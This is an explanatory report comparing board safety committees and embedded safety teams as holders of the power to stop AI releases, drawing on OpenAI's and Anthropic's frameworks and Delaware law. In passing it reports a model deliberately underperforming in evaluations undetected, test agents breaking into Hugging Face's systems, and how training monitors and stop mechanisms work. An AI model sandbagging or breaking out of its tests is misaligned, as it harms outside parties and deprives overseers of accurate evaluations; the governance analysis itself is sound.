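# Advisory committees and embedded teams: who should hold the power to stop an AI release

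## What it means to have the power to stop a release

A release decision is a company's decision to let people outside it, or staff and software agents inside it, use an AI model. Companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), make several of these decisions for each major model, since employees usually get it first, then a few outside testers, then the public. Some of the newest models can find and exploit unknown security flaws in well-protected computer systems, and the companies have published policies on when they will hold a model back. To stop a release under such a policy, a person or group has to judge that the model is too dangerous, and that judgement has to stand despite the objections of colleagues who want to release it.

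Some AI companies give the power to stop a release to a committee of the board of directors, some give it to safety staff who work beside the developers, and most leave the final decision to the chief executive. Banks, aircraft makers and medical researchers have faced similar problems for decades, and much of the evidence comes from them.

### From training to release

In August and September 2026, OpenAI published an unusually full account of one model, GPT-6 Astra. The account shows roughly where someone could step in.

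Training is the first stage at which managers can stop a model. Its later stages use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds, and managers can refuse to start such a run or halt it. In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company also described a much smaller kind of stop, in which automated monitors watch training runs and alert the safety, security and research teams to any likely breach of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within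 30 minutes that the alarm was false. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, which would make continuing training a separate decision.

Testing overlaps with training. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities. A model with High capability significantly widens an existing route to severe harm, and needs safeguards before deployment. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model with Critical capability opens a new kind of threat, and needs safeguards during development. OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could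 not rule out Critical capability in Astra.

Sorting models into these classes is an easily overlooked stop point, and it may matter more than any later vote. If reviewers conclude that a model falls short of High, they can recommend no further action, and the decision never reaches anyone later in the process. The rules also need interpreting. The 2025 text calls for a halt to the development of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. In August OpenAI slowed work on Astra, pausing some of it and continuing other work under stricter controls, but it did not formally classify the model as Critical until 1 September. Somebody had to decide whether "cannot rule out" was enough to trigger the rule, and when the safeguards were good enough to satisfy it.

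*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) treats use inside the company, or internal deployment, as a separate decision, because the most advanced systems will first be used inside the companies that build them, where outsiders cannot judge the risks. It proposes two bodies to supervise internal deployment, a team and an oversight board. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a "blocking" alignment evaluation that the company introduced for Astra and similar models. The evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its makers intend, and staff must wait for the result before using the model internally. But some dangers appear only in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a limited internal trial of a model built for long tasks, in which staff saw failures that earlier tests had missed. They paused access and restored part of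 it after adding new tests and closer monitoring.

When people talk about stopping a model, most mean stopping its public release. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company does not deploy a model whose residual risk (what remains after safeguards) exceeds acceptable levels. The company can also restrict a release instead of blocking it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release of 3 September, described a plan to offer the model broadly while limiting advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, puts incident response after research, internal deployment and external deployment. At that stage the company can still narrow access or withdraw the model, but it cannot undo harm that users have already caused.

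OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after the first public warning about it. The company's accounts of 18 August, 1 September and 3 September give dates, test scores and safeguards in some detail, but they use "we" throughout and name no executive, committee or team that ordered or lifted the training pause. An outsider can tell from them that the company stopped and restarted training, but not whether anyone could have made it stop against its chief executive's wishes.

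### Advising, delaying, vetoing, overriding

People use "oversight" for at least four powers. The weakest is advice, which the recipient may ignore.

A delay postpones a release until a condition is met. For example, Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that the company would slow development and hold the model until it had the right safeguards. The strength of a delay depends on who writes the condition and who judges whether the developers have met it. If the manager who wants the release does both, the delay amounts to that manager's promise to be careful. If someone else judges and can keep answering "not yet", the delay can last as long as a refusal.

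A veto is the power to forbid a release that someone else wants to make. It is hard to recognise from outside because it depends on who made the decision. The Otago Daily Times headline *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) could describe a veto, or it could describe executives calling off a release they had planned themselves. In the second case nobody used a veto, and the same executives remain free to go ahead with the next release.

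An override reverses someone else's decision, and it can work in either direction. A chief executive might release a model that the safety staff wanted to hold, or a board might hold a model that the chief executive wanted to release. A board that must approve every release is in practice a good deal stronger than one that can only reverse releases, though the two look equally strong on paper. When approval is required, management has to come to the board before releasing a model. A board that can only reverse a release has to find out about the problem first, and by then customers may already be using the model.

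### Three bodies that people confuse

An outside advisory council is a panel of people who do not work for the company and have no formal power over its releases. Their advice is valuable because they have expertise and are not on the company's payroll, but they see only what the company chooses to show them. The closest equivalent in OpenAI's published rules is a provision for independent experts, whose opinions internal reviewers may consider as one part of the evidence.

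A board safety committee consists of company directors and has only the powers that the board or an agreement has given it. The chief executive answers to the directors, so a committee of them can, in principle, give management an order it must obey. But the directors are part-time and depend on others to tell them what the tests found.

An embedded safety team consists of employees who test models and build safeguards alongside the developers. They are likely to see a worrying result within hours, and they understand it. They report to management, which sets their pay and can reassign them. A team without a formal veto may still be able to delay a launch that depends on its test results, but this leverage lasts only as long as management keeps waiting for those results.

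A body's title doesn't show how much power it has. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is made up of company leaders, though its name suggests an outside council. The similarly named Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board. OpenAI (2025) described the group as making recommendations to leadership and the committee as performing "oversight" of major releases, which could mean anything from reading a summary to forbidding a launch. Some arrangements, including two at Anthropic, fit none of the three types. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is a single employee who approves risk assessments and release plans together with the chief executive. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has trustees with no financial stake in the company, who can appoint a majority of the directors.

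### Five questions to ask of any body

The following questions get closer to the truth than a title does. They apply equally to a committee, a team or a single officer.

1. What may it decide? The answer can differ from one stage to the next. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only recommends whether to release a model, but under the OpenAI framework it makes the final determination when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model at all. An advisory body therefore holds one binding power, at a point where few outsiders would look for it. A body with a veto over public releases may, conversely, have no say over internal use.

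2. What is it entitled to see? A right to information is worth more than a habit of sharing it, because habits tend to lapse when relations turn bad. Anthropic (2023) has kept a public record of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy since the first version. In April 2026 it formally required regular briefings for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the choice of reviewers. Before such a rule exists, trustees can ask, and management can be slow to answer.

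3. What happens if it does nothing? Committees run late, members fall ill, and a hard case may simply never reach the agenda. At OpenAI, leadership can decide without the Safety Advisory Group, which cannot "filibuster", so silence from the group leaves the way open. The 30-minute rule for training alarms works the other way, since uncertainty there leads to a pause. An institutional review board, the committee that must approve research on human subjects, has the stronger position of the two kinds: without its approval the research may not begin.

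4. Who can override it, and at what cost? Almost any stop can be reversed by someone. What varies is how much the reversal costs the person who makes it. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, argued that companies should identify whoever overrides a pause and record the reasons before the release, so that a chief executive cannot go ahead first and explain later. Sharma also wants boards to ask the finance chief, before approving a launch, what a 90-day delay would do to cash, customer obligations and pay. If the company cannot afford the pause, the pressure to override will be strong whatever the rules provide.

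5. Who can remove its members? OpenAI's leadership appoints the members and the chair of the Safety Advisory Group, and members serve one-year terms. A member who annoys the leadership can therefore expect to be gone within a year, without anyone having to dismiss them. A whole team can also be at risk. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, covered a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, which OpenAI disputes.

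Permission to stop is different from a duty to stop. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause the development of its systems whenever it considers this appropriate, even if its policy does not require a pause. This protects cautious managers from the charge of breaking the company's own rules, but it gives nobody else a way to make incautious managers pause.

### A chain with four links

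The five questions describe a body. To compare two bodies, it helps to ask how likely each is to stop a release that really is dangerous. Four things have to happen in order, and the chance of all four is a product:

chance of stopping the release = chance that someone finds the danger × chance that the news reaches the body × chance that the body says stop × chance that the stop holds

Each chance assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. The third, for example, is the chance that the body says stop once it has heard of the danger. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company's tests find 60% of dangers. A board committee hears of half of these, says stop in 80% of those cases, and successfully enforces that decision 90% of the time. An embedded team hears of nearly all the dangers found, but is less willing to refuse its own managers and easier to overrule.

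| Invented case | Found | Reaches the body | Body says stop | Stop holds | Release stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board committee | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| Embedded team | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.17 |
| Board committee that hears less | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.13 |

With the initial figures, the committee does better, 0.22 to 0.17. If it hears of only 30% of the dangers found, its result falls to 0.13, below the team's. The two tie when the committee hears of about 40%. The team would also come out ahead, at about 0.26, if its stops held as often as the committee's. So showing that one body is more independent or better informed isn't enough to settle the matter, because the same body may be weak at another step in the chain.

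All the results are low, partly because a body cannot stop a dangerous release if nobody has found the danger. If the chance of finding it is 0.6, even a perfect body would miss four dangerous releases in ten. Dangers may also be getting harder to find. In adversarial tests, OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected.

The arithmetic ignores the cost of stopping a safe model, which a company will count, and treats each body as if it worked alone. It also ignores how the links can affect one another. For example, staff may stop reporting problems to a committee that never acts on them, and a team that managers have overruled twice may not object a third time. No one has measured most of these chances at AI companies, so the later sections review evidence on each link, including from industries where people have held such powers for longer.

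## The case for a safety committee of the board

Directors are further from the test results than the people who run the tests, so supporters of a board committee rest their case on its willingness to order a stop and its power to enforce one. Safety staff answer to management, which answers to the board. OpenAI's and Anthropic's businesses are both Delaware corporations, whose boards appoint the chief executive and can dismiss them. The board can therefore replace a chief executive who goes ahead with a launch it has forbidden. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and although he was back within days, no other body in the company could have dismissed him.

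Directors' income also need not depend on the launch. Employees of AI companies often own shares, which rise in value if a model succeeds. A company can pay its outside directors a fixed fee and choose people who earn their living elsewhere. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's committee, heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, a job that does not depend on his relations with OpenAI. But this independence depends on the terms of appointment, and many companies pay their directors partly in shares, which gives them much the same reason as the staff to want a launch.

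The remaining argument is legal. Directors who ignore a serious danger can face a lawsuit, and in the worst case they pay damages themselves.

### What Delaware law expects of directors

The duty of oversight comes from *In re Caremark* (1996). Caremark, a health-care company, had pleaded guilty to mail fraud over payments to doctors who referred patients to it, which cost it about $250 million. Shareholders brought a derivative suit, in which they sue on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. They argued that the directors should have noticed the misconduct. Chancellor William Allen of the Delaware Court of Chancery thought the claim weak and approved a settlement under which the directors paid nothing but Caremark had to set up a compliance and ethics committee of the board. He wrote in his opinion that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system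 for bringing them the information they need, including whether it is obeying the law.

Ten years later, in *Stone v. Ritter*, the Delaware Supreme Court turned this into a test. A plaintiff must show either that the directors utterly failed to set up any reporting system, or that they had one and consciously failed to monitor it, for example by ignoring red flags. Either way, the plaintiff has to prove bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty, and even gross carelessness is not enough. The court classed the failure as a breach of the duty of loyalty, which matters because a Delaware company may shield its directors from damages for carelessness, and most do, but not from damages for disloyalty.

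Allen himself considered this perhaps the hardest claim in corporate law for a plaintiff to win, and for two decades judges dismissed nearly all such suits before trial. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) was an exception. In 2015 Blue Bell Creameries, which made little besides ice cream, caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The company recalled all its products, shut its plants and laid off more than a third of its workforce. A shareholder obtained the board's records, which showed no committee responsible for food safety, no schedule for discussing it, and no rule requiring managers to pass safety reports to the directors. Managers had seen positive tests for listeria in the years before the outbreak, but the minutes contained no sign that the board had heard about them.

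The directors replied that Blue Bell followed food regulations and that managers regularly briefed the board on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court held that this was not enough. Because food safety was "mission critical" for a company with one product, the directors had to make a good-faith effort to set up a board-level system for monitoring it. General briefings by managers, who could choose what to mention, were not such a system. The ruling only allowed the suit to continue, since at that stage a court takes the plaintiff's allegations as true. The parties later settled for $60 million.

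Like Blue Bell, an AI company depends on a narrow range of products whose failure could kill people. A safety committee that meets regularly and has a right to reports is the obvious way to meet the first half of the test. It also exposes directors more under the second half, because once the committee's papers include a report of a dangerous test result, its members can no longer claim that nobody told them. Supporters see this as an advantage, since it gives each director a personal reason to take a warning seriously.

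The duty is weaker than it may sound, however. Directors must set up a system and pay attention to it, but they don't have to reach the right decision, so those who study a warning and approve the launch in good faith are unlikely to be held liable. Delaware judges have mostly applied the duty to breaches of law, and have been reluctant to extend it to business risks that turned out badly. Releasing a dangerous model may break no law, though California's SB 53 narrows that gap a little. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and lets the state fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it, but Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, cautioned that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. In 2023 the Court of Chancery held, in a case about McDonald's, that officers also have a duty of oversight within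 their own areas, so a chief executive or a head of safety could face a similar claim. An officer can often meet the duty by reporting a problem to someone higher up, whereas a board has nobody above it.

Shareholders bring most of these suits, usually because they have lost money, and the public has no equivalent remedy. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Brian Israel, a lawyer at Anthropic, told TIME that this makes it harder for shareholders to sue the board for putting safety first. He also knew of no way for members of the public to sue the board for neglecting the company's mission. At OpenAI, the California attorney general partly fills this gap by supervising the charity to which the safety committee belongs.

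### How OpenAI's committee gained its powers

OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024, initially as an advisory body to the full board. Its members included chief executive Sam Altman, three other directors (Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman) and five senior employees, among them the chief scientist and the heads of security and preparedness (OpenAI, 2024). Paul Nakasone, a retired army general, joined in June. The committee's first task was to spend 90 days reviewing OpenAI's safeguards, so Altman was helping to assess his own company.

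After the review, the board changed the committee's membership. Kolter became chair, with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as members, and Altman and the employees left. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), management would brief the committee on the safety tests for major releases, and the committee would approve a new framework containing the criteria for a launch. The committee also gained the authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. However, it would exercise this oversight "along with the full board", according to the announcement, so it was unclear whether the committee could delay a release on its own.

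The next change came in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by its original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had the power to object, and OpenAI accepted conditions to avoid this. The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI places the committee in the Foundation, outside the business it oversees. The committee may require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release.

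That last provision changes what someone has to prove to stop a release. Under a framework built on thresholds, anyone who wants to stop a launch must show that the model has crossed one, and a team can lose that argument over how to interpret a single test. The committee can accept that a model is below every threshold and still block its release, perhaps because it doubts that the tests measured the right thing. This discretion is valuable when a danger fits none of the categories OpenAI listed.

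The memorandum also requires a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. If the contract works as described, the committee approves launches in advance instead of having to override them. OpenAI has not published the contract. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers at two advocacy groups that have criticised the restructuring, notes that OpenAI has never explained how broadly it interprets "safety and security", so outsiders cannot tell which decisions need approval.

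How much of this was new is debatable, because the memorandum describes the power to halt releases as one the committee already had. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that Kolter told the Associated Press much the same in an interview a few days later. His example was the ability to "request delays", which sounds weaker than a power to forbid releases. The agreement certainly added a requirement to notify someone outside OpenAI. Before it, OpenAI's board could have cut the committee's powers without telling anyone. Now the Foundation must notify the attorney general in advance of any material change, although the memorandum does not require the attorney general's consent.

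The committee has used its power at least twice. Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that it had formally requested two delays and met no pushback. He added that its requests for more data before the final review had held up a model on many other occasions. Not For Private Gain quoted and welcomed the testimony but noted that the public doesn't know which models were involved or why.

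The restructuring left the committee with four members, three of whom also sat on the company's board. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its own board and to the committee, which now has five members if none of the original four has left. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop the method of training models on human ratings of their answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and became a senior adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates advanced models. In that role he recuses himself from all model evaluations and from work on OpenAI.

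Christiano joined despite doubting that the industry, OpenAI included, was on course to reduce the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI to an acceptable level. *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) puts that risk at about 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three, while stressing that these are rough personal estimates. His appointment gave the committee a member who could question a technical briefing in detail and had already published his own risk estimates, though he has only one vote among several.

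### The powers above management at Anthropic

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make ordinary release decisions, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Their risk assessment is a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. The board has a safety and risk committee, but the policy's rules on approval and governance do not mention it and instead give powers to the board as a whole.

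Management can approve a Risk Report alone unless marginal risk analysis plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, in which case both the board and the Trust must explicitly approve it. Anthropic uses this term for reasoning that a model adds only a small amount to a risk that is already high. For example, a new model might give real help to someone building a biological weapon, but a competitor already sells a model that helps nearly as much. When a decision relies on such reasoning to this extent, Anthropic must also explain how its models compare with competitors' models, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

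There is good reason for a higher body to judge a developer's argument that it should release a model because of what its rivals are doing. Every developer can make this argument about the others, and Stelling and colleagues warned that if companies measure risk against each other, their standards could slip together. Managers who want to launch are also badly placed to judge an excuse they can always use.

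The safeguard has limits, though. The board and the Trust approve only the Risk Report, and Anthropic does not publish a new one with every model. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis of the risks, but the approval rule does not cover that analysis. Someone also has to decide whether marginal risk played a "major role". The policy makes the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for judgement calls about its interpretation, so one of the two people whose decision the board would review may also decide whether the board reviews it.

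The board also approves changes to the policy, after consulting the Trust. It receives quarterly updates on staff reports of possible violations, and prompt notice of any confirmed violation that involves a material safety risk. At least one director must receive any complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board or the Trust can also declare that the public version of a Risk Report leaves out too much. For the most capable models, those that could automate AI research, Anthropic must then give outside reviewers a nearly complete version.

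The Trust's main power is its right to choose directors. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its public share sale, a special class of stock generally lets the Trust elect directors and remove those it elected. In practice it controls four of the seven seats. The Trust was designed for five trustees, and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, became the fourth. Quartz (2026) reported at the time that trustees are paid only for their time and service.

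The right to choose directors matters only if the Trust uses it. When Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board, Anthropic announced that the Trust's appointees had become a majority. By early October 2026, one of the Trust's four seats was empty. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), under the rules before the share offering, the remaining six directors could split three to three, and the chief executive would then break the tie. The Trust's failure to fill its seat could therefore have given management the final say on a disputed release.

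Even a full board would have to act on its own initiative. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked who has the final say over releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly requires management to defer to the board. The directors could still order a halt, since a Delaware board has general authority over the company. But outside the marginal-risk case they would be overriding management, and they would first have to learn of the problem. The choice of trustees also matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) judged the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. People who are good at choosing and supervising executives may not spot a flaw in a safety test.

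### What twelve companies have put in writing

OpenAI and Anthropic are unusual in having much board oversight to describe. Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI examined the safety frameworks of all twelve companies that had published one as promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul. They drew up 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each company on each criterion in seven steps from 0% (not mentioned) to 100% (exemplary). The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, and the governance group includes board oversight. One researcher gave the first scores for governance and two others checked them for consistency. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

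On board oversight, OpenAI and the South Korean internet company Naver scored 90%. Anthropic scored 25%, and the other nine companies scored 10% or less. Supporters of board committees can fairly cite these scores as evidence that most of the industry has hardly tried the arrangement, or at least has not committed to it in writing.

The scores do not show that the top-rated boards are better at stopping releases, because the researchers read only the companies' frameworks. They checked whether a commitment was present, not whether it was well designed or kept. A company with an active board and a vague framework would score badly. A company's board oversight score is also a weak guide to the rest of its governance. Anthropic had the highest overall governance score, 49%, partly because of its Responsible Scaling Officer, while Naver scored 18% overall despite its 90% for board oversight.

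The scores are also dated. The researchers scored Anthropic on version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, which the company has since rewritten. Joint approval by the board and the Trust in the marginal-risk case, and the Trust's powers over outside review, would probably earn Anthropic a higher score today. The ordinary procedure has changed less. In the older version, too, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided and then informed the board and the Trust. OpenAI's score excludes the agreement with California because the agreement is not a framework. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still mentioned neither the committee's place in the nonprofit nor its power to halt a release.

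### Part-time directors with seats on two boards

Critics of OpenAI's arrangement doubt that a few part-time directors can supervise a company that may release several major models a year. They also doubt that most of those directors are independent of the business.

The second complaint has a solid basis. Until Christiano arrived, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. OpenAI had promised California that, within a year of the restructuring, a second director would serve only on the Foundation board, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) records the same condition. Christiano, who attends the company's board as a non-voting observer, appears to satisfy it. But if the committee's earlier members remain, three of its five members still owe duties to both boards. Ellen Aprill, a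 specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors with seats on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The Foundation also owns about 26% of the company, a holding that Not For Private Gain valued at close to $200 billion, so a delay that lowers the company's value leaves the charity with less to give away.

OpenAI's answer is a rule, which the company's charter must include, that directors consider only the mission when they decide matters of safety and security. The mission is to ensure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity. The rule also covers the committee's decisions, so a director with two seats has the same duty in both when judging whether a model is safe. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on these duties, though the company's own chief compliance officer helps to provide it. The rule gives a cautious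 director a complete defence against investors who complain about lost revenue. It is harder to enforce against an incautious director, who can describe a profitable launch as good for humanity. Investors who gain from the launch also have no reason to sue.

Shared seats also have some practical value. A committee of outsiders only might not hear of a launch until the papers arrived, while a director on both boards knows what the company is planning and can defend the committee's decision to the people who must carry it out. Shared seats do create a conflict of interest, but it is probably no worse than that of safety staff, who are paid by the company and often own part of it.

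The shortage of time is harder to answer, because full-time staff have the advantage there. Supporters can reply that directors don't need to run the tests, only to ask for the results and refuse to approve anything until they get them. Kolter's testimony suggests that such requests alone have delayed releases. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told LAist that the agreement envisages a "pretty active role" for the committee. But asking good questions takes preparation, and critics found no public evidence that anyone works full-time on helping the committee prepare. Most of the Foundation's visible hiring has been for its grants. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", even though the nonprofit's committee can overrule the company on safety.

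OpenAI could fix much of this without changing any rule. Its agreement with California requires the company to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, research access and technology the Foundation reasonably needs. If they disagree about how much that is, the Foundation's board decides. With its own analysts, the committee could check management's account of a model against the test data instead of relying largely on briefings from the people who want to release it.

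## The case for a safety team inside the company

A company's safety staff already do work that a board committee would need its own analysts to do. They run the tests, and many of them also build the safeguards, so supporters of an embedded safety team want these staff, or people close to them, to hold the power to stop a release. Directors usually see a summary that reflects someone else's interpretation of the results, while the people who ran the tests know which result surprised them and which experiment they had to cut short.

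If a model fails to break into a computer system during a test, it may be too weak, the testers may have given it poor tools, or it may have held back on purpose. OpenAI therefore treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, and its reviewers also consider how sound the tests were. The people who designed the tests are well placed to judge that, though they may also overrate their own designs.

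The tests change quickly. When Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024, it stopped specifying its tests in advance, explaining that its most accurate tests changed too often for prior board approval to be practical. A board that insisted on approving each test would either slow down the testing or approve out-of-date tests.

### Stopping a run within the hour

When OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra in August 2026, it had formed them only "last night". A board committee can call an emergency meeting just as quickly, but only after staff tell it there is an emergency.

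During training there may be no time for a meeting. OpenAI described a monitoring system in which detectors check a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem. Staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so if everything goes to plan they can stop a dangerous run within about an hour without involving the chief executive.

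Carrying out the order takes far less time. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reported that OpenAI can stop a model's output in research work within 35 seconds of an instruction. Work also stops automatically if monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet. In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, which its *Safety* news page describes as a way to track and stop AI workloads. A board cannot operate these systems itself, though it can require the company to have them.

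Staff can also pause some work while letting the rest continue. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused the use of its most advanced models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited and secure way to execute code, then reviewed the remaining workloads one by one to decide which could resume. When it later moved work into more secure environments, it gave priority to safety and alignment research. Decisions like these require people who know what each job does. They are important for safety because a pause that also halts safety research can leave the company no better prepared when the pause ends.

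Most of these jobs would never appear on a board's agenda. The Preparedness Framework covers some systems that OpenAI never intends to sell, including significant AI agents for internal use only, and it lets the company choose a point during development to review a model that might pose a severe risk before release. Anthropic's policy requires the company to publish a risk analysis when it determines that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks than any it has analysed before, either from misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings or from the automation of research. The company has 30 days to publish the analysis, and staff may already be using the model by then, so somebody closer to the work has to decide whether they should start.

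Finally, safety staff can fix a fault as well as object to it. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI trained it to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably, added protections against misuse, and set up monitoring that can stop potentially unauthorised activity. It also isolated the systems on which it develops such models more tightly, and it encrypted checkpoints, the saved copies of a model in training. A manager has good reason to argue with a flat refusal, but can plan around a two-week delay for a fix and may well agree to it.

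People who spend months building a safeguard want it to work, so they may judge it more kindly than an outsider would. Both decision processes described below address this by having other people review the evidence, though those reviewers work for the same company.

### From test result to decision at OpenAI

Two documents describe how OpenAI makes deployment decisions. The Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers the gravest risks, in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 explains how the company complies with new laws in California and the European Union, and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how deployment decisions work. OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach when it published the newer document.

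Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that might help someone with basic training make a known biological weapon, which is the company's High threshold in biology. Staff first run automated tests. For each test, the company has already set a score that would suggest the model has reached the threshold. Staff test a version of the model that almost never refuses dangerous requests, and give it the best available tools, to find out what a determined attacker could get out of it. They then send the Safety Advisory Group a Capabilities Report containing the results and anything that should affect how a reader interprets them.

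The group can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for more evidence. If it asks for more evidence, staff carry out what the framework calls a deep dive, which might include human experts trying to draw out dangerous behaviour or a laboratory study run by an outside organisation. The group can ask for any further test, and this may be its most useful power in practice, because it is much easier to tell a chief executive that the evidence is incomplete than that the product is too dangerous to sell.

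If the model has crossed the threshold, staff write a second document, the Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, how well those safeguards work, and what risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. Under the framework, its proposals should be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which makes them easier for managers to accept but also discourages the group from recommending against release altogether. When members disagree, the chair, who is chosen by the company's leadership, decides what the group recommends.

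The recommendation then goes to OpenAI's leadership, which the framework defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. The leadership can accept or reject it. It makes the final decision on release, decides whether to accept any remaining risk, and controls the resources for safeguards. These resources can be large. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. The board can reverse the leadership's decision.

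If a severe risk develops suddenly, staff can also ask the group to process a report quickly, and its chair is supposed to work with the leadership on an immediate response.

The Frontier Governance Framework requires OpenAI to document why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable, taking account of the group's recommendations and, where appropriate, those of outside experts. OpenAI must also record the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might fail. If one of those conditions arises, a cautious employee can point to what the company wrote. The framework also covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, with a threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

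The April 2025 text appears to be the latest published version of the Preparedness Framework, although OpenAI is replacing it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the rewrite was under way and that most of the document dated back to 2023. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical capability, but Astra seems to have reached it first. The existing text does not set a standard for the safeguards on such a model, so staff had to write one while deciding whether Astra met it. Supporters can fairly say that nobody else had the knowledge to write it. But reviewers who set the standard after seeing the model are under obvious pressure to set it low, especially when the company has a launch in mind.

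### Anthropic's chain and its Responsible Scaling Officer

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, gives the decision to two people instead of one. The company's own experts first assess the risks of its models and draft a Risk Report. Other staff then look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The report and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about any development or release plans that depend on it.

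Staff comments then go to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust along with the decision and the report. An engineer who thinks a test was badly designed can put the criticism in writing and expect the directors to receive it, even if the chief executive disagrees. At many companies an employee would have to bypass a manager to do this. The weakness is that the directors receive the criticism only after management has decided, and by then the model may be in use.

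The policy gives the Responsible Scaling Officer at least these duties:

- proposing changes to the policy when needed
- approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, on the basis of the risk assessments
- checking that major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, are consistent with the policy
- overseeing how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work has enough resources
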